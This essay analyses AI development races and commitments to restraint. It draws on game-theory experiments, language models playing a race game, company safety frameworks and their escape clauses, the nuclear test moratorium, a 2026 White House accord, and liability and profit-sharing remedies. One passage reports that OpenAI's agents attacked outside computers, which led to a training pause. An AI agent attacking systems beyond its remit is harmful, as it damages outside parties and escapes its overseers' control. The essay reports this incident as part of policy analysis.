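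Weber then started with two players and added others at times announced in advance until there were 12. When the newcomers had seen the earlier results, several groups kept their lowest choice above 1, in some cases as high as 7. When the newcomers had not seen them, or when all 12 started together, no group settled above 1. This is some support for beginning an AI agreement with two developers and admitting others who have watched it work. But Weber's newcomers could not affect anyone's payoff while they waited, whereas a developer outside an AI agreement can go on racing.

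### Doubt about where the danger begins

Players can also trust one another and still not know how much restraint is enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, studied this with 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. The threshold averaged 150, so a group could not reach it with the €0.10 chips alone.

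The students first announced a target for the group and a pledge of their own, neither binding, and then bought their chips. When the threshold was exactly 150, each student ended up €16.50 better off if everyone in the group bought 15 chips than if no one bought any. In the other versions, the students knew only the threshold's range, and a computer drew the actual value afterwards.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they had pledged |
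|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 version had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. In the next two versions, every group was certain to suffer it.

The sudden change depends on whether the last chip is worth its price to the buyer. An expensive chip costs €0.95 after the €0.05 it returns. If the range is ten chips wide, each chip within it cuts the chance of the loss by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 20 chips wide, each chip cuts the chance by only five points, worth €0.75, and the buyer does better to keep the money. The students are therefore in a stag hunt when the range is narrower than 15.8 chips and in a prisoner's dilemma when it is wider.

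Uncertainty about the danger can remove the safe equilibrium, while in the weakest-link game that equilibrium exists but players fail to reach it. The safe equilibrium also disappears in Polborn's model of dangerous technologies when the danger grows smoothly from zero. Uncertainty about the size of the loss seems to matter less. In an earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not reduce cooperation.

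This is a reason for AI developers to find out which capabilities are dangerous, and not only how bad a disaster would be. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategies assume that both firms know where the safety threshold lies, but nobody knows this for real models. Better estimates may change little until they are precise enough, because the students did as badly with a range of 20 chips as with 30. Still, groups that face an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups that face none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

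Eight of ten groups succeeded with a known threshold, although groups of that size almost always fail in the weakest-link game. One likely reason is that a student who buys extra chips can make up for one who buys too few, and the pledges helped the students divide the purchases among themselves. One developer's extra restraint can similarly make up for another's lapse when harms add up across the industry, as job losses do, but not when an AI escapes control.

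### A race for two pounds

The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han added speed, a prize and repeated play. They recruited people online, paired them with strangers and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. After five rounds, every further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The prize for finishing ahead was £2.

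The risk of losing everything rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. It applied only to the winner, or to both participants if they tied, whereas an AI disaster would also harm the losers.

Fernández Domingos and Han's main preregistered predictions were that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and that their attitudes to risk, measured with a separate choice among gambles, would affect how they played. Neither prediction held up. In the main analysis, of 338 participants in 172 pairs, people chose unsafe development about 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk. Yet the tolerated failure rate is far higher at 90 per cent risk than at 60.

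In the 10 per cent version, which was added later, 64 per cent of choices were unsafe. This comparison is harder to interpret because 67 of the 97 participants came from South Africa, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60 per cent version. The difference is no longer statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and risk attitudes.

The more interesting results came from unplanned analyses, which are more likely to turn up patterns by chance. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the rival in the previous round, with a coefficient of 0.607. That multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a participant who would otherwise choose either option equally often chooses unsafe development about 65 per cent of the time. In the preregistered type of regression, the coefficient is only 0.28 and narrowly misses statistical significance.

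The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker still. After a round in which both had played safe, each step a participant was behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.3, but this result is statistically significant in only one of the specifications. By the same estimates, participants who had just played unsafe themselves were, in contrast, more likely to do so again if they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han do cite earlier contest experiments in which people took greater risks when they were less likely to win.

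With the larger coefficient, one unsafe move raises the rival's chance of an unsafe move in the next round by about 15 percentage points, which in turn raises the first player's chance by two or three points in the round after. Among people like these, the direct effect of a single failure therefore fades within a few rounds, whereas under tit for tat it could start an endless cycle of retaliation. The first player still keeps the half step gained from the unsafe move.

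This calculation treats the coefficient as a causal effect, which the data cannot establish because each choice depends on everything both players did before. Participants also showed little restraint to begin with. By the estimates of the registered regression, a participant in a typical pair chose unsafe development about 62 per cent of the time even after a round in which both had played safe. The experiment shows how people respond in a race that is already careless, and they may respond very differently to a rare breach of an agreement that has held for years.

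Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of 100 players who copy strategies that earn more than their own. In their reference version, a player almost always switches to a strategy that earns ten units more, a tenth of the prize. In the version that fits the participants best, a player makes that switch only about 52 per cent of the time, and picks a strategy at random in 5 per cent of updates instead of 2.

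Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reconstructed the reference version, which predicts unsafe choices 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time at the three levels of risk. Participants made unsafe choices between 56 and 64 per cent of the time at every level, so the difference was largest at high risk. An equilibrium may therefore predict people's choices poorly, at least when they have little time to learn the game.

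### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In these races each model played against a copy of itself. The table shows their figures for five of the models alongside the predictions and the human results.

| Share of unsafe choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
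|---|---|---|---|
| Reference simulation | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 nearly always chose unsafe development when the risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. Across the risk levels, it chose unsafe development in 33 per cent of decisions over the first five rounds, which implies that it mostly chose safe development at 60 per cent risk too.

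GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human average, but its pattern of play differs from people's. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play by people and models into 11 common patterns, and people followed all 11. GPT-5-nano kept to three of them in 95 per cent of its games, and more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none. A rival's last move carried 48 per cent of the weight in predicting what people did next, but only 4 per cent for GPT-5-nano and 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was close to people on this measure, at 51 per cent, but chose unsafe development much less often.

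The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding in detail, but on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. It could work out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time, update it after a move 22 per cent of the time, and calculate an expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. A model like this can return a valid move in every round even if it cannot work out who is ahead.

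Small changes in presentation also changed the results. When the prompt replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the story around the game affected play if P meant safe but not if Q did. Changing the instruction about the character of the company's executive from the most cautious description to the most daring had a far larger effect, raising the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An experimenter could therefore get almost any failure rate by rewording the prompt, which makes such simulations unsuitable for estimating how often real developers would fail.

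Only the two OpenAI models played in groups of more than two. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with group size, as the theory might suggest it would. GPT-5.4-nano averaged about 55 per cent in two-player races, but that figure is not directly comparable because the larger races had no matching two-player version. Adding players also changed the payoffs in each round and lengthened the prompt, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk. Pham and colleagues decline to interpret these figures as an effect of group size.

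The races with more players show why the evidence on falling behind is hard to interpret. Without any instruction about character, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. With the most daring instructions, it did so 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last. Unsafe moves put a player ahead, so the leaders are often the players that were already taking more risks, and this is true of the human participants too. A test would have to assign leads at random to separate the effect of position on risk-taking from the effect of risk-taking on position.

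### From small games to companies and states

Comparisons from these experiments apply to AI developers better than the rates do. Companies, like volunteers, would probably find it harder to coordinate in large groups than in pairs. But the 56 per cent rate of unsafe choices in the race gives no indication of how often a company would break an agreement.

The small stakes could bias the results in either direction. A participant who chose unsafe development out of curiosity risked a few pounds in a session of about 20 minutes. A company has staff to work out the consequences and far more to lose, so it should make fewer careless choices. But its investors want the prize, which may be large enough to justify risks that nobody would take for £2.

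Short games between strangers leave out much of what might sustain restraint. Developers have competed for years and expect to go on competing. They can talk, sign contracts, hire one another's staff and sue. Weber started from the observation that large firms and communities do coordinate, although large groups in the laboratory almost never did. Decisions in governments and companies also involve many people, who may stop a rash move, but a promise may lapse if the people who made it lose office.

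The games also leave out some of the worst difficulties. Players learned the result of each round immediately, so none of these experiments tested a breach that stays secret for months, which Fudenberg and Koh found could destroy pacing. The experiments also never combined a race for a prize with a disaster that hits everyone. In the race experiment, a disaster hurt only the player it struck, and in the chip game nobody could win by getting ahead.

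Role-playing exercises are less controlled than games in which players choose only between safe and unsafe options, but they can bring out other moves, such as a secret deal or the theft of a rival's model. In Intelligence Rising, for example, policymakers and experts play governments and companies in an imagined AI race. Such exercises can also give officials practice in reacting when an agreement comes under strain.

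A simulated race with human players cannot show how often real agreements would fail, because the designers decide how fast AI advances and the consequences of a breach, and the players know that nobody will be harmed. The organisers also cannot run the same session again with one rule changed, so if an agreement collapses during play, the cause could be the rules, the scenario or one stubborn participant.

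## Company pledges and the conditions written into them

Players in these experiments mostly had to guess what the others would do, whereas companies can announce their plans. Several AI developers have published promises about when they would slow down or stop. Such a promise helps only if rivals believe it, and they may have good reason to doubt even a sincere one.

The payoffs may change after a developer promises restraint. In a stag hunt where joint restraint brings 3 and racing against a restrained rival brings 2, the developer has no reason to break its word. But if a large lead comes within reach a year later and the payoff for racing alone rises to 5, the developer gets 2 less by keeping its promise than by breaking it. A rival that expects this will not rely on the promise.

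Rivals also cannot tell from the wording of a promise whether a developer will keep it, because any developer can use the same words. Suppose half of all developers would keep a promise of restraint once it became expensive and half would break it. If both kinds make the promise, a rival can only estimate a 50 per cent chance that a given developer will keep it. Now suppose the promise includes letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that every developer who would keep the promise accepts this but only one in five of the others does. The chance that a developer who accepts will keep the promise is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83 per cent. A rival willing to accept up to a 25 per cent chance of a broken promise would hold back in the second case but not in the first.

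### Giving up the freedom to change course

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, gave the standard account of commitment in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A promise influences others only if they expect its maker to keep it, and when the time comes the maker may prefer not to. Giving up the freedom to choose can therefore be an advantage. Schelling pointed out that companies benefit from being open to lawsuits, since nobody would lend to a company that no court could force to pay. In his starkest example, a kidnapper wants to let a victim go but fears that the victim will talk to the police. The victim sincerely promises silence but will have no reason to keep quiet once free. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to something the kidnapper could use for blackmail.

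A developer could do something similar with money. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1, suppose it deposits 2.5 with a third party and loses the deposit if it ever races. Racing against a restrained rival then brings 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from restraint. Racing against a racer brings −1.5 instead of 1, which is less than the 0 from restraint. Restraint is therefore the developer's best choice whatever its rival does, and the rival can count on it.

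The rival's response to this knowledge depends on the game. In the stag hunt, the rival does best to hold back too, so one developer can bring about joint restraint by binding itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival races and gets 5, while the developer that bound itself gets 0.

### Three forms of pledge

The simplest pledge is unconditional. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case where they cannot keep its risks below thresholds they have set, with no exception for what competitors do. If one developer breaks an unconditional pledge, the others keep holding back, so the failure doesn't spread. But the developers that keep the pledge get the worst outcome for as long as the other one races ahead, so rivals may doubt that anyone would keep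 it.

A conditional pledge promises restraint only as long as others show it. If rivals believe it and can see one another's actions, it works even in the prisoner's dilemma, because a rival now gets 3 by holding back and 1 by racing. It also protects the developer that makes it from being left behind. But one developer's failure can release all the others. If six developers each fail 5 per cent of the time, as before, and each has promised to hold back only if all the others do, then all six are free to race in the 26 per cent of cases where at least one fails. With unconditional pledges, two or more would race in only 3 per cent of cases. The difference matters only if the world can withstand one racer without disaster, in which case the escape clauses make the danger eight times as likely.

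Mistaken suspicion can have the same effect. If each of the six developers judges its five rivals, and each judgment has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly finding a breach, there is a 26 per cent chance of at least one false finding even when all six have kept their word. The developer that makes the mistake starts to race, which gives the others a real breach to respond to. A clause that took effect only after two confirmed breaches would prevent most of these chain reactions.

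An assurance contract binds its signers only once enough others have signed. Crowdfunding works this way, since backers pay only if a project reaches its target. Suppose the six developers are in a prisoner's dilemma and can sign an enforceable contract that takes effect only if all of them sign. A developer that signs gets 3 if the others all sign and 1 if they don't, because everyone then races. A developer that refuses gets 1 either way, so signing can't leave it worse off. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that the organiser also pay signers a bonus if the contract fails. With a bonus of 0.2, signing would be better whatever the others did.

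However, if five signatures are enough, a developer that refuses while the other five sign gets 5, so each would rather be the one that doesn't sign. Requiring all six signatures removes that temptation but gives every developer a veto. The contract also protects signers only until it takes effect. After that, the consequences of a breach depend on the contract's terms, and if one departure frees the remaining members, a single breach can end the agreement, as with conditional pledges.

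*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a post on LessWrong, proposes an assurance contract for employees. Each would agree to walk away from their work if at least N employees at every frontier laboratory in the world signed the same statement. The first step is a survey to identify what keeps worried researchers from acting, which, according to the post, should be useful even if the walkout never happens. The main difficulty is China, where researchers may be less able to sign, but Western researchers may not want to walk out without them. Signatories also could not be forced to leave once the threshold was met, unlike backers on a crowdfunding site, which already has their payment details.

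### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, when talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva. They did so through separate announcements with conditions attached, without a treaty or inspections. President Eisenhower had offered to stop for a year from 31 October. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November. Eisenhower replied that this freed the United States from its promise, but that it would hold back for the time being, so the moratorium survived its first breach.

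In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume nuclear testing unless the Western powers did. Eisenhower let the American promise lapse at the end of that year and promised only to give notice before testing. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing and gave the French tests as one of its reasons. It began on 1 September and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion anyone has ever set off.

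The Soviet Union had prepared this series in secret while the moratorium was still in force. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks, but did not begin a large series in the atmosphere until April 1962. That year the two countries carried out more tests than in any year before or since. President Kennedy said in March that Americans had learned enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". But in June 1963 he promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Unlike the moratorium, this promise covered only tests that nobody could hide. Within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

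During a pause in training, a developer could likewise collect data, design its next model and reserve chips without breaking its promise, then withdraw and start training the same day. Rivals would learn of the breach at once but still be months behind.

### Escape clauses in the safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards it will apply to a model that has them. Each company has also reserved some freedom in its framework to respond to what its rivals do.

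Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

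Anthropic's pledge had exceptions from the start. The 2023 version allowed for "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" if an actor such as a rogue state was racing recklessly towards a catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. From October 2024, a footnote extended the exceptions to ordinary competitors. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become and press the US government to regulate.

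Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and publishes a roadmap of goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Version 3.0 also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which Anthropic kept in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. TIME reported in February that Anthropic promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

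Under a condition like that, only a leader has to wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a leader also waits, but once the follower catches up, the two firms slow down together. If every developer adopted the condition that TIME described, the duty to delay would end at that point, because neither firm would be in the lead.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high. This left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Second, politicians had come to care more about competitiveness than about safety. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone.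 A RAND report had found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but said that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

One executive put the reason more bluntly, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports. The employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, writing that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. It describes commitment in Schelling's sense, which Anthropic's policy never achieved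 because the company could rewrite the policy whenever it chose.

Critics replied that people had still relied on the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders now thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some considered all such promises by laboratories worthless. In a second post he described the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also argued that if Anthropic does less than it recommends for the industry, it is by its own account doing too little to keep people safe. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that if the policy had always depended on what other companies did, Anthropic could have written that down.

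Anthropic had written part of this exception into the footnote, so the critics overstate how unconditional the old promise was. But under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to invoke the exception and admit publicly that it was doing so. Now development continues by default, and a delay requires a decision by the company's leaders. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate, but rivals cannot count on such a pause when they plan.

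OpenAI's first framework, of December 2023, had no clause about rivals, but the April 2025 version added one. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change. It also promised to "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

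Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, since they would protect society only if everyone applied them. It added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Unlike OpenAI's clause, this reservation can apply even if no rival has released anything, as long as others have not adopted similar rules.

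The companies' reasoning matches Polborn's model, in which a developer adds no danger by loosening its restrictions to match those of the loosest developer. That reasoning fails if each careless developer creates a separate danger, because every company that lowers its safeguards then adds to the total. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival is better than simple matching, but the other two companies could then cite OpenAI's change as a reason to lower their own safeguards. If six developers in turn each raised the risk by 5 per cent, an increase none of them considered meaningful, the total risk would rise by 34 per cent.

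Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, a rival's success would trigger restraint instead of ending it. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival qualifies, and a company that considers itself the most careful will rarely decide that another does.

### How companies kept earlier promises

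The largest study of compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on the eight commitments made in 2023, based on what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17 per cent on it, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

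These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about how would score zero. None of the eight commitments limited the pace of development, so the scores give no direct estimate of how often a developer would break a promise to slow down. They show that outsiders could not verify much of what the companies had promised, a difficulty rivals also face.

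Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices already found in the 12 documents would have scored 52 per cent. Almost none of the frameworks specified the level of capability at which the company would pause development, which makes it hard to tell when a company has broken its promise.

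Companies have occasionally assessed their own compliance. In October 2024, Anthropic listed where it had fallen short of its own policy in the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of others, and replaced some tests the policy specified. It judged the resulting risk to be minimal and responded partly by relaxing the rules, for instance by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it also widened the list of insiders that the standard does not have to protect against.

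Since switching to public goals, Anthropic has met some of them early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that by October the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months before the target date. Goals like this one reward a company for doing what it already wants to do. A promise to hold back a profitable model is harder to keep, so meeting these goals is weak evidence that a company would keep such a promise.

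Promises about resources are also hard to keep. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, and Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share. The pledge gave a number, but outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping it until former employees talked to a reporter.

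### Calls to slow down and an accord on controls

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They asked the US government to back international work on the methods and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that they asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slower pace now, and thinks this allowed so many people to sign. He quotes figures putting the signatories at about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

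Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, called the text "softpedaling" and objected that it mentioned "emerging risks" instead of extinction. The vague wording makes signing easier, so a signature is weaker evidence of how much the signer would give up. The list of names could still be useful, because everyone at each company can see that people at the others share their worries, and knows that the others can see this too.

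Amodei's essay of 12 September went further, proposing a commitment by Anthropic itself to admit outside evaluators, common limits for laboratories in democratic countries, and a negotiated speed limit with China. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) argues that the first step is credible because the company gives up money, secrecy and freedom to manage, whereas the other two are demands that would also bind its competitors.

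The rivals responded in a similar way, and none of them accepted a limit on how fast their own company could go. Altman wrote that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators with employee-like access. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated an earlier suggestion that competitors should examine one another's models before release. According to Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, Hassabis favoured an industry-wide standards body that would test new models.

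Amodei and Altman also disagreed about antitrust law. Amodei wanted exemptions, because competitors who agree to slow down together may be illegally restricting output. Holland & Knight warns that existing legal protection for joint research covers such agreements only partly. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work on shared standards. The legal risk falls mainly on promises that competitors make to each other. A company can slow down by itself without this risk, but a promise to do so is the easiest for rivals to exploit.

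Others suspected the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that the rules would protect established companies from newcomers, and questioned whether the evaluators were independent. It reported that Anthropic had since hired the consulting firm Accenture to do the evaluations for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with that much to lose may hesitate to publish unfavorable findings, which would make the commitment less of a sacrifice for Anthropic and therefore less convincing.

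On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes its premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Other leaders, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement and that Trump called it "morally binding".

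The first deadlines came out of a meeting at the White House on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce controls, including ones to stop models entering computer systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, which makes these promises firmer than most earlier ones. But neither the four layers nor the deadlines limit how fast a company may develop AI, so a company could meet them all while racing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press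 ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The companies have slowed down only through separate decisions that no earlier pledge clearly required. After its agents attacked outside computers in July, OpenAI stopped training its newest model for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in mid-September. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's pause is evidence against the claim that no company will hold back alone, and it costs the company sales while its rivals continue.

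A developer can pause releases, however, and still keep developing models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with hidden capabilities, a firm builds a secret lead by developing models it has not yet deployed. Rivals can see that Anthropic has stopped releasing new models but not how quickly it is building the next ones. The company has promised a policy framework on the pace of development itself by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

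## Outside enforcement: liability, shared gains, treaties and sabotage

A company loses little by breaking a pledge if nobody outside it can punish the breach. Courts, governments and treaty bodies can make racing less profitable or restraint more profitable, and governments can also stop a project by force.

The prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, T = 5, S = 0 and P = 1 shows what each kind of intervention does.

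| Measure | R | T | S | P | Tolerated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Fine of 3 on a developer that races alone | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Fine of 3 on every developer that races | 3 | 2 | 0 | −2 | Any |
| Lone racer gives half its payoff to its rival | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | Any |
| Reward of 3 each if both hold back | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Reward of 3 to any developer that holds back | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Any |
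| Sabotage that stops a lone racer 45% of the time | 3 | 2.75 | 0.9 | 1 | 71% |

A measure creates a safe equilibrium if it brings T below R. If it also brings P below S, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. Fines and rewards work only by changing a developer's incentives, so they don't stop a developer that races whatever its payoff. Sabotage can also stop such a developer.

### Fines and liability

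A fine that is too small can leave one developer racing. If every racer is fined 1.5, a developer still does better by racing when its rival holds back (3.5 against 3), but worse when its rival races (−0.5 against 0). In equilibrium one developer races and the other holds back, which is still unsafe. Unreliable collection also weakens a fine. A developer that expects to pay a fine of 3 only 60 per cent of the time loses 1.8 on average, less than the 2 it gains by racing alone.

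Tan proposes a liability that only the first state to deploy AGI would pay. In the model, a shared disaster deters neither state because the leader and the follower suffer it equally, and a private liability removes that symmetry. Tan sets the liability at 2D, twice one state's loss from a disaster, so that the deployer takes the other state's loss into account. In the earlier example, with an even chance of a safe AGI, an investment cost of 1 and D = 10, each state prefers deploying to following once AGI is worth 2. A liability of 20 raises that threshold to 22, the value at which deployment would start to benefit the two states combined if there were no liability.

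By the model's own formulas, the liability only moves the suicide region, though Tan describes it as closing the region. This is the range in which states deploy at an expected loss. The liability also reduces what the leader expects to earn, so a state now breaks even only at a value of 32, and between 22 and 32 it would still rather deploy at a loss than follow. The liability does stop deployment from leaving the two states worse off in total, before counting the forfeited money.

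Nobody could collect damages after a disaster that killed everyone. Tan therefore proposes that the developer deposit the money in advance, in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and lose it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. In Tan's formula, however, the developer is liable only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. If an uncertified deployer is sure to lose its deposit, a deposit of 10 deters it as much as a liability of 20 does in the example.

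Even so, no company or state could deposit enough to cover the damage from a global catastrophe. Tan accepts this but argues that a smaller deposit still helps, since each extra unit raises the value at which states deploy. A state that expects total dominance may be willing to lose the deposit in order to win. The proposal also needs a regulator with power over every developer in the race. Such a regulator exists for companies within one country but not for the United States and China.

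Penalties can also do harm where the developers face no dilemma. In Han and colleagues' model, when the prize is near and unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones if their chance of losing everything is below 33 per cent. At 20 per cent they earn 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as much, so a rule that made both of them safe would cut their earnings by a sixth. Regulation helps the developers only between 33 and 78 per cent, where racing leaves both worse off. Han and colleagues found in a 2021 follow-up that punishment can slow innovation needlessly and that rewarding safe developers avoids this in several scenarios. A regulator that also counted harm to the public would have reason to step in well below 33 per cent.

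### Sharing the prize

Tan's other remedy is a "windfall clause", an agreement that the winner will give the loser part of its gains. In the model, the loser's share has to be close to half before it has much effect. The value at which states deploy rises from 2 to 5 with a share of 30 per cent, to 10 with 40 per cent, and to 22 with about 45 per cent. At that point the leader expects to break even, so sharing, unlike liability, closes the suicide region. If the two shared equally, neither would gain anything by being first.

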